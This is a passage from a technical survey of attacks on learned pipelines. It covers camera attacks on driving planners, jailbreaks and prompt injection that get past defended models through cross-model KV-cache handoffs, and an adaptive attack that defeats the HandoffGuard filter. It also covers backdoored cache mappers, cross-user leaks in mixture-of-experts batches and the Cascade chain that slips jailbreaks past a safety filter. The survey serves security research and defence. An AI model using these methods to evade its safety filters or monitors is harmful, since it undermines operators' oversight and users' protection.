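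DERAIL needs one or two seconds to alter each picture, which is too slow for live video. A single alteration, prepared in advance and applied to every frame, still produced collision rates of 15% to 45%. But it hardly worked on planners from a different family, so the attacker would need a close copy of the target. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so other drivers can't react to the car's mistakes.

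Two of the four planners already score each candidate path for collision risk and for staying on the road, but those scores come from learned modules that depend on the same corrupted features. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend following the scoring head with a filter that isn't learned and uses geometry to check whether the chosen path hits an obstacle or leaves the road. An attacker could then no longer succeed just by changing the scores.

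They didn't test such a filter. It would need reliable positions for the obstacles and the road's edges, and if those came from the attacked camera, the attacker could try to corrupt them too. Lidar would be a better source, at least against an attacker who controls only the camera picture.

### Training against noise at every interface

Developers can also try to make the learned modules more robust. Adversarial training usually adds noise only to a model's input, but MA²T, a method from Zhang and colleagues, also adds it at every interface between modules. In UniAD, it adds noise to the camera picture and to four internal connections: tracking to motion, map to motion, motion to occupancy, and motion to planning. At each training step, a five-step gradient search finds noise that raises the combined error of all the modules, and the model learns to perform well despite it. Training against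 the combined error protected the plan better than training against each module's own error or against the planning error alone.

A module whose error falls quickly could dominate the training, so MA²T adjusts how much each one counts. Every 100 batches, it divides each module's latest error by the previous one to get a ratio R. With N modules, it then calculates

g = exp((R − average R) / standard deviation of R),

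new weight = 0.2 × old weight + 0.8 × N × g / (sum of all g).

Modules that are improving slowly get more weight. The three weights that Zhang and colleagues report stayed between 0.98 and 1.02, although the formula as printed should spread them much further apart. Without the weighting, the planning error rose from 1.23 to 1.31 metres, so the weighting seems to help only a little.

MA²T worked better on UniAD than on VAD. These are the planning errors in metres, with the standard attack applied to the picture:

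| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.43 |
| UniAD, MA²T | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| VAD, original | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| VAD, MA²T | 1.08 | 0.89 |

For UniAD, this is a reasonable trade-off, and a better one than ordinary adversarial training, which left an average error of 2.10 metres under attack and 1.42 metres in normal driving. VAD's average error fell by 0.04 metres under attack but rose by 0.35 metres in normal driving. The trained VAD also planned more accurately under attack than in normal driving, which suggests that the attack was weak or that one of the figures is wrong.

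The attacks on MA²T used only five steps. Under DERAIL, GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose from 32% after five steps to 61% after fifty, so longer attacks might undo some of MA²T's gains. Against five-step, plan-targeted noise at the interfaces between modules, MA²T reduced UniAD's error by 58%, to about 2.5 metres.

Zhang and colleagues also ran both models in CARLA, applying one noise pattern to every frame. UniAD's driving score fell from 39.4 to 37.9, and MA²T brought it back to 38.9. VAD's fell from 37.7 to 25.6. With MA²T it was 35.4 according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so it is unclear whether MA²T recovered most of the loss or very little of it. A perfect score is 100, so both models drove poorly even without an attack.

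On recorded data, UniAD had looked much more fragile than VAD, but in closed-loop driving VAD's performance dropped far more. A developer who chose between the two by planning error under attack would have picked VAD, which drove worse when attacked. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed. Still, tests that leave out part of the car can mislead in either direction. They overstated the danger of the early stop-sign patterns and would have understated the danger of the projector attack.

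## Attacks through hidden states passed between models

Few attackers could write to the hidden states of models inside a car, but those of language models are more exposed because operators store them, send them between machines and have begun to convert them for use by other models. A model that receives another model's hidden states may answer a question without ever having processed the text that the answer depends on.

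### What a model keeps after reading

Most language models are transformers, which compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token of a text at every layer. To write the next token, each layer computes another list, the query q, and compares it with the stored keys. It then outputs a weighted average of the stored values,

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where the weights add up to 1 and wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d), with d the length of a key. The keys determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values determine what it contributes. Together they form the key-value (KV) cache. A model that has this cache can continue a text without processing the earlier tokens again.

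The cache is far larger than the text. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each, and every key or value contains 128 numbers, for a total of 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at the usual precision. Keeping the cache is still useful because processing a long text again takes time. In LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025), the Chinese company Ant Group reports that reusing a stored cache cut the wait for the first token by 84% on average.

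### A handoff in three steps

Keys and values depend on a model's weights, so one model can't normally use another's cache. A cross-model handoff gets around this in three steps. The source model S processes the text x and produces a cache. A mapper M, which is a learned module, converts that cache into the form the target model uses. The target T then writes the answer from the converted cache. Instead of T(x), the system computes

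T(M(S(x))).

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, describe a mapper that NVIDIA built from linear regressions. They ran both models on 500 educational web texts and fitted a separate regression for each set of keys or values in the target. For keys, it is

predicted keys = XW + b, with W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

X contains the source's keys from several layers, and Y contains the target's keys for the same tokens. Both have their means subtracted, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

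For a text of about 32,000 tokens, converting the cache from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 32-billion-parameter version took 0.28 seconds, while the larger model needed 7 seconds to process the text from scratch. The receiving model kept 73–98% of its normal accuracy in four of the six model pairs tested, but only 42–44% in the other two. Heo and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but did not measure safety.

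### Why safety training may not carry over

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions inside untrusted text. This training can change both how a model encodes a text and how it continues from the encoding. In a handoff, another model encodes the text, so any protection in the target's own encoding is lost. The target learned to continue safely from caches it had computed itself, and this training may not cover converted caches, which are slightly different.

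The mapper isn't designed to preserve safety either. Its regression minimises the average error on ordinary web texts. In NVIDIA's best pair, the mapper explained 79% of the variation in the target's keys and 65% of the variation in its values. The unexplained variation evidently matters little for test questions, but it might include small differences that the target needs to tell a command from a quotation.

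*AnchorKV* (2026) provides separate evidence that refusals depend on what is in the cache. Some systems discard part of the cache to save memory. *AnchorKV* changed the rule for what to discard to take account of a direction associated with harm, and the jailbreak success rate fell from 68% to 13%.

### Injected instructions in *Latent-in-the-Middle*

Suppose a coding assistant is fixing a bug described on a web page. Its main agent is trained against prompt injection but, to save money, delegates reading the page to a cheaper subagent. Today the subagent would usually return text, which the main agent would process itself. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a design in which the subagent's cache instead passes through a mapper to the main agent, which answers without having encoded the page.

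Baser and colleagues tested handoffs in three model families: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3. They used four types of mapper, including NVIDIA's, and fitted each one twice, once on web texts (the published default) and once on chats, for a total of 24 settings. Jailbreaks generally succeeded more often through a handoff than against the target alone, most consistently when the attacker supplied the source model.

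The injection test used only the Llama pair, with its eight mappers. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had trained to ignore instructions in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data. The source was Llama 3.2 3B, which had no such training. In one benchmark, the researchers planted an instruction to print a fixed word in 208 documents, with eight variants of the attack. In the other, paragraphs contained an unrelated task, such as a coding request. The answering model carried out the planted instruction at these rates:

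| Who encoded the text | Who answered | Fixed word | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended 8B | Defended 8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 3B, default mappers | Defended 8B | 26–30% | 7–12% |
| 3B, chat mappers | Defended 8B | 2–44% | 11–20% |
| Undefended 8B, no mapper | Defended 8B | 32% | 20% |
| Undefended 8B | Undefended 8B | 35% | 25% |

The highest of these system-level rates, 44.2%, came from a mapper called SwaT fitted on chats. The lowest, 1.9%, is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because with that mapper the target refused the whole request on 46–69% of the prompts in one group of attacks.

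The row without a mapper is the most informative because it involves no conversion error. The two 8B models are similar enough that the defended one can use the undefended one's cache directly, and it kept its usual accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics. It still lost about 92% of its protection on the first benchmark and 78% on the second. Most of the defence therefore depends on which model encodes the text, so a more accurate mapper would probably not restore it. Training the subagent the same way might help more, but the experiment didn't test this.

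The target encoded only the final token of the prompt, so even the user's request reached it through the subagent's cache. A main agent could instead encode the request and take only the web page from the subagent. No published mapper supports this, and Baser and colleagues expect that the defence would still fail, given the result without a mapper.

### Correcting the converted cache

Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a small network that adjusts the converted cache before the target uses it. If c is the list of keys and values for one token at one layer, the guard replaces it with

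c + r · U · GELU(D · c′),

where c′ is c with its keys and values scaled to a standard length, and r restores the original scale. The matrix D compresses the list to 64 numbers, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and U expands the result to full size. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing.

The researchers trained the guard to make the first 32 tokens of the target's reply match those it would have produced if it had processed the text itself. They used 1,000 harmful, harmless and borderline prompts, and alternated between the normal source and one altered to remove its refusals. With the altered source, the targets gave harmful answers to 52–60% of test requests without the guard and 23–27% with it. When the targets processed the requests themselves, the rate was 19–30%.

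On long prompts, the guard adds 4–8% of the time the target would need to process the text. That is at least as much as NVIDIA's mapper takes on its longest texts, but most of the time saving remains. The standard guard lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 1.8 points and hardly changed how often the target refused safe requests. A stronger version, also trained on perturbed inputs, doubled Llama's refusal rate on safe requests from 7% to 14%.

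The guard works less well against prompt injection. On the fixed-word benchmark, the standard version reduced the injection success rate from 30% to 10%, but the target refused 24% of the injected inputs, up from 7%. With the stronger version, the success rate fell to zero, but the target refused 94%. An attacker who can plant text could stop the agent from doing its job, even without taking control of it.

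An adaptive attacker with access to the stronger guard's weights can still defeat it. Baser and colleagues used those weights to retrain the altered source model to produce caches that get past the guard, and within 300 training steps the target models gave harmful answers to 73–88% of requests. The same retraining without the guard's weights left the rate at 9–12% on the two model pairs tested. The guard had learned to restore an internal signal that normally accompanies refusals, but the adaptive attack left that signal at its usual level and made the reply begin with agreement. Operators would therefore have to keep the guard's weights secret and would still need to know where a cache came from.

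### Altering a cache on its way

Even if the source is honest, someone could change its cache before it reaches the target. According to *KVShareArena* (2026), the reader of a cache can't easily verify what another party wrote. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies this in a system that needs no mapper because every agent runs the same model. Several specialists each see part of the evidence, and each sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. The caches total about 279 megabytes per question. On 7,405 questions, the coordinator answered 45% correctly with the caches and 24% when the specialists sent only text.

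On a smaller set of 65 questions, replacing part of one specialist's cache with random numbers cut accuracy from 32% to zero. A module that checked only the text helped little, because the written statement could still be plausible. A filter for unusually large numbers caught all 65 corrupted caches. But when a white-box attacker kept the numbers at their normal size, the filter caught none, and accuracy fell to 8%.

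Brito and Baquero's better remedy is a cryptographic check. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the cache, the sender's identity, the session and the written statement. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the cache if the codes differ. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These counts mostly test the record-keeping, because earlier runs hadn't stored complete caches. However, separate tests confirmed that changing a single number invalidates the code. When the coordinator ignored the rejected cache and used the others, accuracy on the 65 questions returned to 34%.

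The code only protects a cache that an honest sender has already produced. The attacks Brito and Baquero measured came from compromised specialists, which can compute a valid code for a malicious cache.

### A watermark that should break

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the evidence of origin into the cache itself. The sender picks 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value and adds a small amount α or −α to each, following a pattern of signs σ that depends on a secret key. A marked number is V + ασ. The verifier multiplies it by the same sign and gets

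σV + α,

because σ² = 1. Over many numbers, the σV terms mostly cancel, while α remains. Without the key, an observer can't tell which numbers carry the mark.

In tests with four agents, caches scored at least 0.291 when checked with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. The mark didn't measurably change the agents' accuracy. A version that ties the key to the question stopped 499 of 500 attempts to reuse an old cache for a new question. Marks from earlier agents also stay in the cache, so the operator can notice when a later agent has discarded its input and made something up.

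The watermark is meant to be fragile, so that any harmful change to the cache also damages the mark. The results don't bear this out very well. One of the attacks, from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), shifts a cache along a direction computed from earlier pairs of clean and attacked caches. These are the average scores and the resulting accuracy on a set of mathematics problems:

| Change to the cache | Watermark score | Accuracy |
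|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92% |
| Compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93% |
| Shift, strength 1 | 0.306 | 87% |
| Shift, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1% |
| Random noise in the values | 0.291 | 0% |
| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1% |

Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under attack, but "detection" here means that the verifier still found the mark. Their rule accepts any score above 0.01, so it would accept every cache in the table. A stricter threshold on this score wouldn't solve the problem. Scores of untouched caches vary with a standard deviation of about 0.009, so 0.302 is an ordinary score, and harmless compression lowers the score more than the shift that ruined the answers did.

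The researchers also added noise to 17 of the model's 36 layers and used scores for individual layers to identify all 17, with no false alarms. But this required comparing 500 altered caches with the clean originals, which a receiver wouldn't have. They suggest that operators could use typical scores as a baseline, but they didn't test this on individual caches. So far, the watermark is strong evidence of who produced a cache but weaker evidence that nobody has changed it.

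### An intact cache can still be unsafe

Codes and watermarks address only the integrity of a cache, meaning that it reaches the target as the sender produced it. They don't address the safety of the handoff, which depends on whether the target behaves well when it uses the cache. In the injection test with the Llama models, the subagent encoded the page and the mapper converted the cache as designed, without tampering, yet the defended model followed the planted instruction up to 44% of the time. All of those caches would have passed a perfect integrity check. Conversely, 8-bit compression changes a cache without making the answers worse.

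A mapper also complicates the integrity check because it changes every number in the cache. The receiver would have to verify the sender's code before the conversion and then trust the mapper. Beheshti and Xu's watermark requires agents with the same architecture, and they leave handoffs between different models to future work.

Trusting the mapper is risky too. Baser and colleagues planted a backdoor in mappers by adding examples to their training data. With the default mapper for Qwen3, a trigger in the prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 21% to 38–49%. Without the trigger, the rate was about 14% with the backdoored mapper and 22% with the clean one, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have judged the backdoored mapper safer.

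Operators would need to encrypt caches as well as authenticate them, because integrity checks don't keep a cache private. With the same default mapper, Baser and colleagues recovered 95% of the prompt's tokens from converted caches, including every name, diagnosis and account detail in 500 invented records.

### How widely systems pass caches

Reusing a cache with the same model is already routine. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores caches outside the processor's memory and shares them between machines. PegaFlow, a cache service built for production, can serve several models on one machine (vLLM, 2026).

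A shared cache store can pass one model's hidden states to another even without an attacker. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that shared stores for vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, could give one variant of a model a cache computed by another, because the cache's label didn't record which variant had produced it. The mix-ups produced no error message, but accuracy fell from 94% to 64% in one test. Adding the variant to the label prevented them, with no measurable delay.

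Deliberate handoffs through a mapper are still mostly confined to research. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) lists methods for variants of one model, different sizes within a family and unrelated architectures. Baser and colleagues point to one company that began offering converted caches as a hosted service in November 2026. Their experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, not a commercial product.

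Lost accuracy may slow adoption. Every mapper that Baser and colleagues tested lowered the target model's general-knowledge score by 3 to 14 points, and some lowered its mathematics score by far more. Chains of handoffs did more damage, with mathematics scores dropping by 28 to 92 points after six in a row, depending on the setting.

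## Attacks through shared batches, data filters and hardware

The shared caches that confused one model variant with another created a connection that no system diagram shows. Servers create another when they process several users' requests together. They batch requests because fetching a model's weights from memory takes time, and one fetch can serve the whole batch. Each user should get the same answer as if their request were processed alone, but some designs don't guarantee this.

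### When an expert runs out of places

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several smaller networks called experts. A learned module, the router, scores the experts for each token and normally sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Mixtral-8×7B, an older open model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

Popular experts can become overloaded, so some designs cap the number of tokens that each expert accepts per batch. With n experts, k experts per token and N tokens in the batch, the usual cap is

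k × C × N / n,

rounded to a whole number. C sets the amount of slack, and C = 1 leaves just enough room if the tokens spread evenly.

Suppose a layer sends each token to one of two experts, A or B, and the batch contains eight tokens. With C = 1, each expert accepts four. An attacker sends four tokens that the router scores highest for A. Another user also sends four, one of which scores highest for A. If the router assigns places in batch order and the attacker's tokens come first, A is full by the time the user's token arrives. Some systems then send the token to B. Others drop it, so it skips the experts and passes unchanged to the next layer. The token would have gone to A if the user's request had come first.

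Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, tested this kind of attack on Mixtral. Mixtral normally doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so they added a limit of 38. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each. The attacker controlled seven, and the eighth, the victim's, asked for 1 + 1. Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 26% and "1" about 20%. The attacker changed tokens at random, checked the model's output scores, and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, leaving no room for a token from the victim's prompt, and "1" had become the most likely answer.

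The correct answer had led by only six percentage points, so this was an easy target. The attacker also had to place the victim's prompt last in the batch. The attack failed when it came first, or when each expert could accept at least half of the batch's tokens. The finished adversarial prompts also caused an error on one of two other sums.

Removing the cap stops the attack completely. Shuffling the batch, raising the cap and choosing experts partly at random each defeated the random search too. But Hayes and colleagues offer no guarantee for these partial fixes, and they expect an attack using gradients to be much stronger.

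### Recovering another user's prompt

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) exploited expert-choice routing to read a victim's message. Under this rule, each expert takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens in the whole batch.

The attack recovers one token at a time. If the attacker knows that a message begins with "hel" and guesses that the next letter is "l", they submit "hell" along with filler text that takes all but one of an expert's places. If the guess is right, the attacker's last letter and the victim's fourth letter have identical scores and tie for the remaining place. The software breaks ties by batch order, so the attacker's letter gets the place only when the attacker's prompt comes before the victim's. The attacker runs the batch in both orders and checks whether the output for their own prompt changes as it would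 if their letter lost the place. If the guess is wrong, the scores differ and the same letter ranks higher in both orders.

The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full, with up to about 100 queries per letter on average. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, which they changed to expert-choice routing, and they rounded some of the model's numbers to create exact ties. They also limited the guesses to 26 letters and a space. Trying all 32,000 tokens in Mixtral's vocabulary would take over a thousand times as many guesses, although a language model could suggest likely ones first.

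The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the batch order, and the victim's message in every batch. To interpret the outputs, the attacker also had to work out which experts had processed each token. Each extra layer of eight experts multiplies the number of possible routes by 2⁸, or 256. Yona and colleagues consider the attack infeasible against real systems in its current form. They suggest randomising the batch order, the cap or the routing, but they mainly recommend keeping different users' data independent.

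### Whether current servers still mix requests

Current servers still let one user's request affect another's answer, though usually in a weaker way. Both attacks need a cap on how many tokens each expert accepts, which unmodified Mixtral doesn't have. In the first few mixture-of-experts layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed rule picks the experts from the token's identity alone, so other users can't influence the choice there. A cap could still cause tokens to be dropped. Operators may want one for speed, since *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) reports that dropping 12% of overloaded tokens made a version of Mixtral 85% faster.

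Newer time-saving methods make the choice of experts itself depend on the batch. A server has to fetch every expert that any token in the batch needs. According to *XShare* (2026), 32 tokens together used 62% of the experts, and 64 tokens used 95%. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) changes the routing so that a batch needs fewer experts.

Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, set a fixed limit on the number of experts instead. For each token and each expert the router has chosen, their method estimates

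(router's weight)² × (length of the expert's output)²,

which measures how much the result would change without that expert. It adds up the estimates over the batch and fetches the experts with the highest totals. An expert that matters to only one user can lose its place to experts that many users need, so an attacker with enough requests in the batch might be able to push it out deliberately. The method produced 22–60% more text per second while staying within 0.4 points of normal accuracy, but this was on ordinary benchmarks, which don't test for deliberate crowding.

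Even models without experts can answer the same prompt differently in different batches. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the software groups its sums differently for different batch sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one prompt, run 50 times in batches of varying size, produced three or four different outputs, depending on the software. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes the inconsistent outputs of nearly all language-model services to varying load.

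vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a beta setting, off by default, that makes outputs independent of the batch, and lists several mixture-of-experts models on which it works. Without it, an attacker could change the batch size by sending more requests, but would probably struggle to steer the resulting small rounding differences towards a particular wrong answer.

Compression can create a stronger link. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, checked 1,680 model files from a public collection. Their program labels each number with the user whose input could have affected it and follows the labels through every operation. If each output carries only its own user's label, the program has proved noninterference, meaning that no user's input can affect another's output. It proved this for 361 files,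 found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the rest.

All the leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers to 8 bits, using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch to set the scale. If the values run from −1 to 1, the 256 levels are about 0.008 apart. If one user's input widens the range to −10 through 10, the gap grows to about 0.08, and the numbers for every user in the batch become less precise. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be hard to exploit.

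Someone who can edit the model file can do far more damage. Küchler and colleagues added a few operations that copy a victim's output to the attacker whenever the attacker's prompt contains a trigger. Another version made three models repeat the victim's prompt, with success rates of 93% to 100% at the most vulnerable layers. The checker detects such changes, but its proof covers only the input sizes it has analysed, so operators need to run it on every size they use.

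### Filters that reveal what they filter

Data can also leak through the software around a model. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of component that handle one input differently depending on other people's data.

A training-data filter removes duplicates or suspicious examples. To find out whether a certain picture is in the training data, an attacker adds a copy with the wrong label. If the original is there, a filter that deletes every copy of a duplicated picture removes both. The attacker tests whether the finished model has learned the wrong label. If it hasn't, the original was probably present. The attack detected 98% of the pictures that were in the data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Without duplicate removal, an earlier attack that also planted false examples detected at most 6%.

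A tokenizer is an input preprocessor that splits text into tokens using a vocabulary built from training text, and that vocabulary may contain private names. To learn the vocabulary, the attacker states a fact, adds padding and then asks about the fact. The model can process only a limited number of tokens, so a correct answer shows that the padding took up few enough for the fact to still fit, which reveals how the tokenizer split the padding. With about 820 million queries, the attack can recover the whole vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, including several Reddit usernames.

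Output filters can block text that matches the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used the filter in GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, to date its training data to October 2021. In another experiment, they added 1,000 secret keys to a filter's list without training the model on them. They wrote prompts that made the model almost certain to produce a chosen piece of text unless the filter blocked it. By testing one piece at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter, using roughly 350,000 queries per key.

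A query filter may look for attacks by comparing each request with earlier requests from all users. An attacker can then find out whether another user has submitted a picture by submitting it and seeing whether the filter rejects it as a near-copy. In a test with 2,000 pictures, this method identified every picture that another user had already submitted, with no false alarms.

### How removing duplicates voids a privacy proof

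Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of a computation. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible trained models

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, so the trained model reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. A common method, DP-SGD, does this by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

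If a filter F removes near-duplicates before training, the system computes M(F(D)). The proof about M then applies only if F(D) and F(D′) differ in at most one record. Debenedetti and colleagues showed how an attacker can make them differ in hundreds of records.

Their filter gives each picture an embedding of length 1 and treats two pictures as duplicates if the dot product of their embeddings is at least 0.9. Suppose the target picture has the embedding (1, 0, 0, …). The attacker creates pictures with embeddings close to

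(0.9, 0.44, 0, …), (0.9, 0, 0.44, …),

and so on. The dot product of each with the target is 0.9, but with one another it is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Without the target, the filter therefore keeps all the planted pictures. With it, the filter treats the whole group as duplicates and keeps only one.

With 256 planted pictures, adding or removing the target changes about 256 records in the data that reaches M. When k records differ and δ is 0, the limit weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). For ε = 1 and k = 256, the limit is e²⁵⁶, which gives no meaningful protection. The attacker can tell whether the target was present just by checking whether the model has learned the planted pictures.

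Debenedetti and colleagues trained 128 models this way on CIFAR-10 images. Where the standard calculation gave ε as 1, 1.5 and 3, they estimated the true values for the system to be at least 7.5, 17 and 22. An ε of 22 means a ratio of more than three billion to one, which is too large to observe directly with 128 models, so these estimates probably depend on statistical assumptions. The gap in the proof exists regardless of those assumptions.

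The component guarantee for M is still correct, but it depends on an assumption about the input that the filter breaks. To exploit this, an attacker must be able to add training data and know roughly how the filter works. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because a record that appears many times also weakens the protection. A valid system guarantee would have to cover the filter and the training together.

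### Combining software flaws, hardware faults and jailbreaks

Banerjee and colleagues sketched a chain from prompt injection to flipped bits in 2024. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tests the parts of a similar chain. It considers a pipeline in which one module rewrites each request, a safety filter checks it, and a language model answers it. The rewriting could spoil a carefully worded jailbreak, so the attacker first uses a software flaw to crash that module. The system treats the module as optional and continues without it. A hardware fault then alters the safety filter's copy of the request in memory, so the filter approves the altered text while the language model receives the original jailbreak.

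In tests, the altered copies got past the filter 72–94% of the time, depending on the kind of fault, and the jailbreak worked on about 82% of requests. Banerjee and colleagues calculated a system-level success rate of 57–77% by multiplying these figures by fault rates of 97% and 99% from other studies, which assumes that the steps succeed independently. The attacker must also run a program on the same physical machine as the filter, which may be hard to arrange in a large data centre.

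Training the filter to recognise more jailbreaks wouldn't help much, because it never receives the real request. Developers could make the system refuse requests whenever the rewriting module is down. They could also compare the filter's copy of the request with the language model's before releasing an answer.

Hardware can leak data even when it is working correctly. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) warns that an attacker who learns which experts processed each token in a mixture-of-experts model may be able to reconstruct a user's prompt, and recommends treating records of these choices as sensitive.

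### The price of isolation

Making answers independent of the batch takes extra time. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with its two faster configurations, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. It recommended the feature mainly for debugging. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a reproducible answer cut the whole batch's output per second by 56%, because every request had to use the slower software.

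LLM-42 avoids this by generating text at normal speed and rechecking only the requests that need reproducible answers. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape. It was faster than LLM-42 when every request needed a reproducible answer, but LLM-42 could match or occasionally beat it when few did. Operators want these methods mostly for reproducibility. If the model limits how many tokens each expert accepts, the methods may not stop an attacker from filling an expert.

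Giving each user a separate batch would remove the connection between users, but would waste much of the hardware. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, has 64 experts per layer to route between and uses six of them for each token. If 64 users each need one token, a shared batch fetches at most 64 experts per layer, or one per user, while separate batches would fetch six per user.

Separate machines would also keep out the attacker's program that *Cascade* requires. But as Banerjee and colleagues noted in their earlier review, cloud companies run different models on the same hardware to make better use of it, and a machine reserved for one customer sits idle whenever that customer has no requests.

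Some precautions take much less time. Shuffling a batch is almost instant, although it does not guarantee protection. Küchler and colleagues' checker took less than 30 minutes even on the most complex models, and operators need to run it only once for each version they deploy.

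## Numerical bounds and contracts for pipelines with learned parts

Küchler and colleagues' checker can prove that one user's input never affects another user's output, but it can't bound how far a user's own output might move when an attacker slightly alters that user's input. Proofs of such bounds often start with a limit on how much each module can amplify a change.

### Multiplying the worst cases

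The Lipschitz constant of a module is the most that its output can move per unit of movement in its input. If the encoder h has the constant L_h, then for any two pictures x and x′,

distance from h(x) to h(x′) ≤ L_h × distance from x to x′.

The next module, g, has its own constant, L_g. Its output moves by at most L_g times the movement of the embedding, so the output of the pipeline g(h(x)) moves by at most

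L_g × L_h × distance from x to x′.

Two correct specifications may not be compatible. Suppose one team proves that h's output features change by at most 0.1 when the picture changes by up to 0.01, and another team proves that g keeps its answer as long as the features change by no more than 0.08. The first bound allows a feature change of 0.09, which is too large for the second, so the two proofs don't certify the pair for picture changes up to 0.01. If the first team's figure comes from a Lipschitz constant of 10, the proofs do certify the pair for picture changes up to 0.08/10 = 0.008.

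This gap doesn't mean that an attack exists. The features may never move by as much as 0.09, or may do so only in directions that don't affect g's output.

Products of worst cases are usually far too pessimistic for this reason. Take two modules that each process a pair of numbers:

h(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂) and g(a, b) = (0.1a, 10b).

The modules h and g each have a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product of their constants is 100. But g(h(x)) returns x, so its true constant is 1. The product is too large because it allows for both modules stretching the same direction, and here they stretch different ones.

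The error grows with every layer. A network of 20 layers, each with a constant of 2, has a bound of about one million. If its top score leads by 10, the bound guarantees only that picture changes smaller than 10/(2 × 1,000,000), or 0.000005, won't change the answer. The smallest possible change to one pixel in an ordinary digital picture is nearly 800 times as large. An attacker avoids this error by using a gradient through both modules, which measures their combined effect directly.

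### One certificate for a denoiser and a classifier

Developers can avoid multiplying the modules' separate bounds by proving one bound for the whole pipeline as a single function. Randomised smoothing does this for classifiers. The system classifies many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoiser in front of the classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing classifier, with no further training.

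Let f be the denoiser followed by the classifier. The system's answer for a picture x is the class c with the highest probability

P(f(x + noise) = c),

where the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability p_a and the runner-up has p_b, the answer stays the same for every picture within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

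Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The proof works because the distributions of noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. A noisy copy could often have come from either picture, so the probability that f outputs a given label can't differ much between the two. This is true of any f, however fragile, and the proof doesn't depend on what passes from the denoiser to the classifier. The purifier DiffPure has no such proof.

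A poor match between the two modules still makes the certificate less useful. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised picture as

x + σ × (true noise − estimated noise).

The classifier therefore receives images containing the denoiser's errors, and it may not have trained on anything similar. Carlini and colleagues found that removing the noise in many small steps, as diffusion models normally do, could add realistic details that belonged to the wrong class. Removing it in a single step gave blurrier images, but the classifier recognised them more often. The denoiser's errors lower p_a, which shrinks R, but they can't make a valid certificate false.

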